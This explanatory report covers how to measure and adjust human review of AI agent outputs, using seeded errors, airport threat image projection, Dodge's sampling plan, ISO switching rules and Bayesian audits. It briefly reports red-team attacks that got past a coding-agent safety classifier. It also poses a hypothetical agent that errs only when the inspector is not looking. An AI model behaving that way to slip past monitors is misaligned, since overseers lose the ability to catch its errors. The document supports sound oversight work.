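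*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies randomly sample AI-generated research outputs and record any defects, along with the kind of human review each output had. These defects are real errors, which is an advantage over artificial tests. But some defects surface late or never, and the paper notes that people may disagree about what counts as a defect in scientific work.

If a firm chooses at random which outputs to review, it can estimate *h* even though many defects stay hidden. Suppose the purchaser reads 500 drafts and sends another 500 unread. Of the unread emails, 50 are wrong and vendors complain about 20. She catches a fifth of the errors in the drafts she reads, so 40 wrong emails go out and vendors complain about 16. The group she read draws 20% fewer complaints, which equals her hit rate. The estimate works even though vendors report only 40% of the errors,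 as long as they report the same share in both groups.

The choice of drafts has to be random because if she reads only the riskiest ones, the reviewed emails might draw more complaints than the others, even if she is good at catching errors. The samples also need to be large, because a difference between 16 complaints and 20 could easily be chance. If the errors she misses are the subtle ones that vendors also overlook, the method will overestimate *h*.

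### Seeded errors and a corrected error rate

Seeding known errors among the real drafts is a quicker way to measure *h*. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* relays advice to do this periodically and share the results anonymously with the whole team. The software must stop a seeded draft from going out if the reviewer approves it. The firm should also exclude seeded drafts from *r*, or they will make the agent look worse than it is.

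To estimate *a*, someone can recheck the rejected drafts and count the correct ones. The firm can then rearrange the equation for *r* to find the error rate:

*q* = (*r* − *a*)/(*h* − *a*)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With *r* at 2.9% and *a* at 1%, the error rate is 10% if the hit rate is 20% (1.9 ÷ 19), and 2% if the hit rate is 95% (1.9 ÷ 94). The next table shows what happens if the firm estimates its hit rate from 40 seeded errors.

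| Seeds caught | Hit rate (95% confidence interval) | Estimated error rate (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 40 | 20% (10.5–35%) | 10% (6–20%) |
| 38 of 40 | 95% (83–99%) | 2.0% (1.9–2.3%) |

The estimate is precise for the attentive reviewer and very rough for the inattentive one, because when *h* is small, a few points either way change the result a lot. In the top row, escaped errors could be anywhere from about 4% to 18% of drafts. The firm would know that it has a serious problem but not how large it is, so it should audit approved drafts.

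These ranges also exclude any uncertainty in *a*. If the inattentive reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of correct drafts instead of 1%, the estimated error rate falls from 10% to 5%. If *a* is higher than *r*, the formula usually gives a negative error rate, which means the measurements are inconsistent.

### Fictitious threats in airport X-rays

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. In a practice called threat image projection, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately sees whether it was one of the added images. Without these images, a screener might work for years without seeing a bomb, and nobody would know whether she could recognise one.

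*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the fictitious threats. Earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum, and these screeners must pass a test before they return to screening.

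The data can also show when attention declines. EU rules let screeners inspect X-rays for only 20 minutes at a time, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which the hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, by 2% at first and then faster. A record of how many bags screeners flagged could not have shown this, because fewer flags might just mean fewer suspicious bags.

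Riz à Porta and colleagues then had 51 screeners rate how realistic 600 of the images were. The screeners judged 34% to be unrealistic, either because the threat was badly placed in the picture or because no terrorist would hide it there. One example was a gun lying on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray to be unrealistic, but only 8% of those projected onto bags.

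Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate likely overstates how well screeners would find real threats, since unrealistic ones are probably easier to spot. They still consider it a fair way to compare screeners, because those who do better on the projected images also do better on a separate certification test. An office could likewise use seeds to check whether one reviewer misses more than another, or misses more in the afternoon, while treating the exact percentage with caution.

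Results can also go uncollected. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that some airports had not sent their results to the national database in any of the years it examined, although they were required to. This happened because software was incompatible and results were not uploaded automatically. The missing results limited how the security agency could use the data to improve training.

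### How seeded errors can mislead

If seeds are easier to spot than real errors, the correction makes the AI look better than it is. Suppose the inattentive reviewer catches 20% of real errors but 40% of the seeds. The estimated error rate is then 4.9% instead of 10%, and the estimate of escaped errors falls from 8% of drafts to about 3%.

Seeds can also be harder to catch than real problems. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier in auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after some improvements. Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, so Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

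A firm could make its seeded errors more realistic by reusing the agent's own past mistakes. But if it uses only those that reviewers caught, it will again choose errors that are easy to catch. Mistakes found through complaints or audits are better, because at least one person has already missed them.

Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people missed fewer rare targets when the experimenters mixed in known targets and told them afterwards whether they were right, apparently because targets then seemed more common. If one in a hundred of the purchaser's drafts contains a real error and her manager adds errors to four more, she will see errors five times as often and may read more carefully.

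That is good for the emails, but it complicates the measurement because a hit rate from one week of heavy seeding may not apply to weeks without it. Airports avoid this problem by seeding all the time, so the measured rate applies to normal working conditions. An office could do the same with a small, steady share of seeds.

The seeds should also cover different kinds of error. In the probe experiments, people seemed to direct their search towards items that resembled the known targets. If every seed is a wrong date, the purchaser may become very good at checking dates but no better at checking addresses. Her manager would then see a high hit rate that applies only to dates.

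### Why rates need splitting

The purchaser's 29 rejections may not be spread evenly across the thousand drafts. She might have rejected 9 of 950 routine reminders and 20 of 50 emails about changed payments. Her overall rejection rate would still be 2.9%, but her rate for the payment emails, where mistakes do the most harm, would be 40%. Proqtor recommends splitting approval figures by type of action because a total "can hide a dangerous tail".

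Or two people may have shared the work, with one rejecting 29 drafts out of 500 and the other none. Blaming the second reviewer would be unfair if she had all the easy drafts, so the manager should compare people who receive a random mix of work. Different kinds of check also need separate figures, because an average can hide large differences between them. Claude Code users, for example, reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans.

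Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Kovrr describes a declining override rate as "automation bias visible in the data", which it might be, but the rate would also decline if the agent improved or users learned to give it better instructions. If reviewers kept catching the same share of seeded errors, that would suggest improvement, while catching a smaller share would suggest that they had become less attentive.

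Combining a rejection rate from one study with a hit rate from another is especially risky. Claude Code users reject 3% of prompts, and Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Even if every rejection were right, dividing the first figure by the second would imply that 22% of the agent's requests were dangerous. Dividing instead by 39%, the share of silent defects that programmers fixed in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, would give about 8%.

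Neither figure is meaningful, because the 3% comes from users at work, who may reject a command because they changed their minds or prefer another approach, while the 13.6% comes from paid testers faced with a single, clearly dangerous command. The correction works only when *r*, *h* and *a* come from the same reviewers doing the same kind of check on the same kind of output, with the same definition of an error.

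### Rejection targets

ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* suggests that a rejection rate consistently below 5% may indicate rubber-stamping where some disagreement is expected, but acknowledges that the AI may be accurate. A rate that low is therefore a possible reason to investigate careless approval, but 5% would be a bad minimum target to set for reviewers.

If the purchaser had to reject at least 5% of her thousand drafts, she would have to reject 21 more. With the good agent, only one error is left among the drafts she approved, so at least 20 of the new rejections would be wrong. With the weak agent, she could meet the target by rejecting 21 more drafts at random, which would catch about two more errors. Her rejection rate would look healthier in both cases, but the emails would hardly improve. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also says that a high correction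 rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases as well.

A maximum rate causes the opposite problem, because a reviewer close to the limit has a reason to let doubtful outputs through. Even a target hit rate on seeds can backfire if the manager ignores false rejections, since someone who rejects everything catches every seed. It is better to treat an unusual rejection rate as a reason to audit, and to judge reviewers on *h* and *a* together.

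### The 10–15% escalation target

Some practitioners recommend a different target, which is for an AI system to send 10–15% of its decisions to a person. In *How to Build Human-in-the-Loop Oversight for Production AI Agents*, Wells (2025) calls this level "sustainable", 20% manageable, and 60% a sign that the system needs recalibrating. Wells gives no data or calculation for these figures, and he works in marketing at Galileo, which sells tools for monitoring AI.

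The escalation rate is the share of outputs sent to a person, so it corresponds to the review share, *s*, if she checks everything she receives. It is easy to confuse with the rejection rate. TinyFish, a company that writes about AI agents, attributes the same 10–15% escalation target to the consultancy Mavik Labs and wrongly infers that any checkpoint with an approval rate above 85% is misplaced. If an agent escalates 120 of 1,000 decisions and the reviewer rejects 6 of those 120, the escalation rate is 12%, which is within the target, and the approval rate is 95%.

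The advice can also conflict with itself. Wells recommends escalating decisions when the agent's confidence is below a threshold, usually 80–90%, and adjusting the threshold until 10–15% of decisions go to a person. But if 40% of an agent's decisions fall below 90% confidence, the firm can reach 15% only by letting through decisions it had considered too doubtful. Teams can also meet such a target by relabelling. VirtusLab's *Policy-based auto-approval* recommends that at least 60% of code changes qualify as "Green" and merge automatically, but warns that teams far above 60% may be defining Green too loosely.

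A percentage also doesn't show whether the workload is sustainable. If an agent makes 100 decisions a day and 15% need a half-hour review, one person can review them all in a full working day. If it makes 1,000, the same 15% will take about ten people.

The available figures don't support the target either. Fitkin's *How We Decide When an Agent Hands Off to a Human* reports that Salesforce's customers had an escalation rate of 32% over fourteen months, at least about twice the recommended maximum. During that time the average agent went from two skills to six, so the agents may have been improving while taking on harder work. In the READY tests, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 needed people to review about 30% and 39% of cases to reach the accuracy target, so both would have missed it under a 15% limit.

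TinyFish also cites a Stanford study of 51 company deployments. The median productivity gain was 71% where people handled only exceptions and about 30% where they approved everything. TinyFish attributes almost the whole gap to where companies put the checkpoint, but companies probably keep full approval for harder and riskier work. The study may support sending people only the exceptions, but it doesn't show that 10–15% is the right share to send.

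The right share depends on how much time catching an error saves. When a caught error saved 100 minutes, the purchaser did best to read only the 100 doubtful drafts out of her thousand, which happens to meet the target. If a caught error saved 300 minutes, the break-even error rate would fall to 0.83%, below the 1% error rate of her routine drafts, so she should read all thousand.

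## Adjusting the amount of checking from results

The purchaser doesn't know her agent's error rate at the start, and that rate can change later, so she needs a rule for checking less after good results and more after bad ones. Factories have used such rules since the 1940s.

### Dodge's plan

In 1943 the quality-control engineer Harold Dodge proposed a plan for inspecting goods that come off a production line one at a time. *GERT Analysis of Dodge's CSP-1 Continuous Sampling Plan* (Shankar and Mohapatra, 1994) describes the steps. The inspector checks every item until *i* in a row are good, then checks only a random share *s*. When she finds a bad item, she goes back to checking every item until another *i* in a row are good. She repairs or replaces every bad item she finds.

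Suppose the purchaser uses this plan with *i* = 50 and *s* = 10%, and catches every error she sees. If 2% of the drafts are wrong, she has to read 87 on average before she gets 50 good ones in a row. She then samples until she finds an error, which takes 50 checks spread over 500 drafts. In a typical cycle of 587 drafts she therefore checks 137, or 23%. In general, the share she checks over the whole cycle is

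*s* / [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)ⁱ]

If 10% of drafts have errors, she checks about 1,930 drafts on average before she sees 50 good ones in a row, and the sampling that follows lasts only 100 drafts. Overall, she checks 96% of the drafts. The plan comes fairly close to Deming's all-or-none rule without requiring her to know the error rate.

About 0.4% of the worse agent's drafts go out with an error, compared with 1.5% of the better agent's, because she checks many more of the worse agent's drafts. The percentage is highest, at 2.2%, when about 4% of drafts are wrong before checking. Dodge designed the plan around this maximum, and a firm can lower it by choosing a longer run or a larger share.

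These are long-run averages. In simulations, Mayureesawan found them accurate for production runs of about 2,000 items or more. Someone with a few hundred drafts will check more than the formula gives, because she starts with full review.

### When the reviewer misses errors

Dodge's formulas assume a perfect inspector. If the purchaser catches only a fraction *h* of the errors, the amount of checking depends on how often she rejects work, so the real error rate *q* in the formulas must be replaced by *qh* (ignoring false rejections). The table compares a perfect reviewer with one who catches 20% of errors.

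| Error rate | Perfect reviewer: drafts checked | Perfect reviewer: drafts escaping with an error | 20% hit rate: drafts checked | 20% hit rate: drafts escaping with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0.8% | 11% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 23% | 1.5% | 12% | 2.0% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% | 14% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% | 23% | 9.5% |

In the bottom row, the weak reviewer rejects 2% of the drafts she reads, the same share a perfect reviewer would reject from a much better agent. The plan therefore has her check only 23% of drafts, and about 9.5% of all drafts go out with an error. Even if she read every draft, 8% would still go out with an error. Under the plan, her manager also sees no sign that anything is wrong. If her attention declines further, she will reject fewer drafts and the plan will have her check even less.

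False rejections keep the amount of checking too high. If the agent never made a mistake but the purchaser wrongly rejected 2% of its drafts, she would keep checking 23% of them indefinitely. A colleague can prevent this by confirming each rejection before it counts as an error.

### When the error rate changes

Dodge's 2.2% limit also assumes a steady error rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits escaped errors without this assumption, but the limit is higher. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) gives it as (1 − *s*)/(1 + *is*), or 15% for the purchaser.

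The 15% comes from imagining an agent that writes 50 perfect drafts while she reads everything, and then only wrong ones until she catches one. Catching one takes ten drafts on average, and the other nine go out, so 9 errors escape in every 60 drafts. Hryniewicz reports a description of this pattern as the work of an "evil demon" who knows when the inspector is looking. Few agents will behave like that, so 15% is very pessimistic.

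A sudden jump in the error rate is more realistic. While the purchaser samples one draft in ten, each wrong draft has a one in ten chance of being read. If she catches every error she reads, an average of nine wrong drafts get through before she catches the first. That average is the same whether the error rate has jumped to 5% or to 50%, but the nine get through sooner at 50%. If she catches only 20% of the errors she reads, the average is 49.

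Hryniewicz notes that returning to full review after a single error causes frequent switches between full review and sampling, which are hard to organise. He reviews several gentler versions. In one, the inspector keeps sampling after the first bad item and returns to full inspection only if she soon finds another. A later version adds a check of the next four items, to give some protection against a sudden decline in quality. Another has several levels of sampling, so the share of items checked falls in steps as good results accumulate.

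### Switching rules for batches

The standard ISO 2859-1 applies the same idea to batches. An inspector checks a sample from each batch, and the buyer accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the result. The inspector starts with normal inspection, then tightens or relaxes it based on recent results. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives the main thresholds.

| Change | What triggers it |
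|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | 2 failures within 5 or fewer consecutive batches |
| Tightened to normal | 5 batches in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | A running score reaches 30 |
| Reduced to normal | 1 batch fails |
| Tightened to no more acceptance by sampling | 5 batches fail under tightened inspection |

A producer qualifies for reduced inspection only after a sustained good record, and loses it after one failed batch. The new edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) adds a further step in which the inspector skips some randomly chosen batches if the producer and product qualify.

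ISO lists uses for the standard outside factories, including records and administrative procedures. The purchaser could treat each day's drafts as a batch and hold them until she has read a sample. If the sample contained too many errors, she would read the rest before any went out. This would delay every draft, including the ones she doesn't read, whereas Dodge's plan lets unread drafts go out before she finds the first error.

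ISO's rules are meant for a series of batches that one producer makes using one process, and they call for separate records for different processes. A team with two agents should therefore keep two records, and a new model arguably needs a new record.

In an older text from the same series, ISO acknowledges that many firms don't apply the switching rules, "for a variety of reasons or excuses". A team that checks AI work could have its software automatically change the share of work the team reviews, so that tightening doesn't depend on a busy manager remembering.

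### How much evidence justifies checking less

If a person audits 50 drafts and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 6%. For a true rate of *q*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* audits is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence, which is about 3/*n*. This assumes that each audit would find an error if there were one.

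| Audits, all without an error | Error rate could still be as high as | Chance that an agent with a 0.4% error rate gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 96% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 82% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 67% |
| 352 | 0.85% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2% |

Ten clean runs rule out only very bad agents, though Viktor considers them enough to move to spot checks. The fourth row comes from Lijo. Under his model, at the costs in his example, checking isn't worthwhile when the error rate is below about 0.85%. Showing that an agent is below that threshold takes 352 clean audits, or about 440 if the auditor catches only 80% of errors.

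Even an agent that is wrong 0.4% of the time, less than half the threshold, would pass this test only about a quarter of the time. A team could instead get the same confidence by allowing one error in about 560 audits.

Showing that checking isn't worthwhile takes far fewer clean audits when errors do less harm. If checking is worthwhile only above an error rate of 7.5%, 39 clean audits are enough.

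The 3/*n* rule applies when the team fixes the number of audits in advance and counts every result. An agent with a 10% error rate will eventually produce 50 good drafts in a row, and a manager who looked only at that run would conclude that the agent's error rate was below 6%. A run of 50 is therefore weak evidence for ending checks permanently, but it is a reasonable trigger for reducing them in Dodge's plan, where one error reverses the decision.

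### Updating an estimate

Bayesian updating starts with a range of plausible error rates and revises it after each audit. A Beta distribution is a convenient way to represent this range. Its two parameters, α and β, work like counts of wrong and correct outputs. Each error the team finds adds 1 to α, and each correct output adds 1 to β. The average estimate of the error rate is α/(α + β).

Suppose the team begins with α = 1 and β = 1, which treats every error rate as equally likely. After 100 audits with one error, α is 2 and β is 100, so the mean estimate of the error rate is about 2%. If the break-even rate is 2.5%, there is still a 28% chance that the true rate is above it. The team can weigh that chance against the hours it would save by checking less, which is more useful than a pass-or-fail result. It can also look at the estimate after every audit without fixing the number of audits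 in advance.

When no audit finds an error, the two methods give nearly the same result. From the same starting point, the Bayesian calculation needs 351 clean audits to put the error rate below Lijo's threshold with 95% probability, compared with 352 for the other method.

The starting values can greatly change the number of audits needed, though. If a similar agent at the same firm had an error rate of about 2%, the team might begin with α = 1 and β = 49, and would then need 303 clean audits. But if the team set β to the hundreds of clean runs a vendor claimed on its own tests, it would need no audits of its own. A prior should come from the same kind of work and count for fewer audits than the team plans to do.

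Neither method detects drift by itself, because both assume the error rate is constant. If the error rate jumps to 10% after 1,000 clean audits, and the next 50 audits find five errors, the Bayesian estimate is still only about 0.6%.

The team can make the estimate respond faster to sudden changes by giving old results less weight. If it multiplies α and β by 0.98 before adding each new audit, the record behaves as though it contained only about the last 50 audits, and the estimate after those five errors is between 6% and 7%. However, a record that short can't show that the rate is below about 6%, even if every audit is clean, so the team can't use it to prove that an agent is very reliable.

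It therefore makes sense to use a long record to decide when to check less and a quick alarm to decide when to check more. Hryniewicz likewise argues that sampling plans should have automatic alarms for a decline in quality. When the team knows something has changed, it shouldn't wait for an alarm. The US military standard in Integrated Publishing's *MIL-STD-1916* requires a return to full inspection when a product's configuration changes, or when production stops for more than three operating days, even if nobody has found a defect.

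### A procedure for AI work

These rules suggest the following procedure for an organisation that is introducing an AI agent.

1. Sort tasks into tiers by how much harm an error would do and how easily someone could reverse it, as Dayos did with its tickets. Keep full review for actions that are both harmful and irreversible, and wherever the law requires a human decision.
2. Begin every other tier with full review too. Have a colleague confirm the rejections.
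3. Measure the hit rate with seeded errors or by auditing approved outputs, and use it to estimate the error rate.
4. If the estimate is clearly below the tier's break-even rate, lower the review share in steps. Check the results again before each new step.
5. Keep reviewing a random sample, even if the results stay good.
6. Return to full review after an agreed number of errors, or after any change to the model, the prompt or the task.

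The first and fourth steps follow a long-standing principle in quality control that inspection should increase with the importance of what the inspector is checking and decrease as quality improves, according to a passage quoted by NIST, the US standards institute.

The procedure combines parts that people have tested separately, mostly in factories and airports, so good results for one part don't prove that the whole works for AI. The trial by Zhou and colleagues comes close to testing the whole procedure, but its schedules were based on error rates estimated beforehand and didn't change with the results. Lijo's reviewers adjusted to the error rate he gave them, but they were AI models. Claude Code also adjusts to results by returning to manual approval after repeated blocks, but Anthropic gives no hit rate for this.

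### One team's numbers

Suppose a purchasing team's agent prepares 250 reminders, 100 changes to orders and 10 payments a week. One reviewer has 40 hours a week for checking, and a check takes her six minutes on average. Her manager also adds 15 seeded errors a week, so she has 375 items to check, which takes 37.5 hours. Because she has so little time to spare, an item waits 90 minutes on average before she starts on it.

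Catching an error in a reminder saves 100 minutes, and catching one in an order change saves 600. The team can't recover a wrong payment, so the reviewer will always approve payments before they are sent.

After four weeks of full review, she has caught 48 of the 60 seeded errors, a hit rate of 80%. A colleague has confirmed 16 real errors among the 1,000 reminders and 16 among the 400 order changes, or 1.6% and 4%. Dividing these by the hit rate gives estimated error rates of 2% for reminders and 5% for order changes.

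The break-even rate for reminders is 6 ÷ (0.8 × 100), or 7.5%. Their error rate is well below that, and would be only 2.4% even if the reviewer's true hit rate were 68%, the bottom of the 95% confidence interval. For order changes the break-even rate is 1.25%, so she should keep reading all of them. The team has her read half of the reminders, and then one in ten if the results stay good. It keeps seeded errors at about 4% of what she reads.

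| | All reminders | Half of reminders | One reminder in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks per week, including seeded errors | 375 | 245 | 141 |
| Reviewer hours per week | 37.5 | 24.5 | 14.1 |
| Average wait for a check | 90 minutes | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Wrong reminders escaping per week | 1 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Wrong order changes escaping per week | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last step gives the reviewer 23.4 more free hours a week than full review. The extra wrong reminders take up 6 hours, so the team gains about 17 hours, and its order changes wait three minutes. Most of the reduction in the wait comes from the first cut, which is a good reason to make it even if the team is nervous about the second.

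The team now needs a rule for when to return to full review. The reviewer checks one reminder in ten, or 25 a week, and at the current error rate she will catch at least one mistake in about a third of weeks. Returning to full review each time would be tiresome, so the team does so only after two confirmed errors in the same week. At the current error rate, that will happen by chance in about 6% of weeks. If the error rate jumps to 10%, the rule has a 61% chance of detecting the change in the first week and an 84% chance within two weeks.

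The team can tolerate a late alarm for reminders. In a week when 10% of them are wrong, the team loses about 7 hours by checking one in ten instead of all of them, but in a normal week it saves 17. Checking only one in ten order changes would be a bad idea, because it would save 9 hours of checking a week but let through errors that take up 36 hours.

After an alarm or a model update, the reviewer reads every reminder for a week. She will catch about 4 errors if the rate is still 2% and about 20 if it has risen to 10%, so one week is enough to tell the two rates apart.

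This only works if the team keeps some of her time in reserve. If her manager gives her 23 hours of other work, she can't go back to full review without dropping it, and a backlog will build up. The team should also decide in advance that reminders will wait if she falls behind, because it will be tempting to send them unread. A decline in her hit rate could also go unnoticed for some time, because at six seeded errors a week it takes ten weeks to collect another 60.

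If she had caught only 12 of the 60 seeded errors, the same 16 confirmed errors in each group would imply that 8% of reminders and 20% of order changes were wrong. She would miss 16 wrong order changes every week even though she reads them all. The team would need to improve the check before deciding how many reminders and order changes to read.

### Responding to a high rejection rate

Suppose that, after a few months, the reviewer rejects 40 of the 100 order changes in a week, and her colleague agrees with all 40. She already reads every change, so the team can't increase the share it reviews. It could add a second reviewer, but it may find a fix that takes less work by looking at why the changes were rejected.

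If 30 of the 40 have the same fault, the instructions are probably the cause. Perhaps the agent writes delivery dates with the month first and warehouse staff read them with the day first. Adding one line to the prompt could prevent most of the rejections. Once the prompt changes, the earlier results are out of date and the team should start a new record.

If the errors look different but come from the same step, such as reading the new date in the vendor's message, the team should move the check to that step. The reviewer then has only one short line to read.

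If the faults have no common cause, the team should consider withdrawing the task from the AI. If checkers catch 80% of wrong changes, 40 rejections in 100 changes mean that about 50 were wrong and 10 got through. Checking takes six minutes per change, and redoing the rejected ones by hand, at 12 minutes each, adds an average of almost five. The errors that get through add an average of 60 more, bringing the total to about 71 minutes per change. An employee who did the work herself and made mistakes in 1% of changes would need about 18 minutes per change, including the time lost to those mistakes.

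The switching rules for batches have a similar limit. After five batches fail under tightened inspection, the buyer stops accepting goods based on samples, because by then the problem lies with the supplier.
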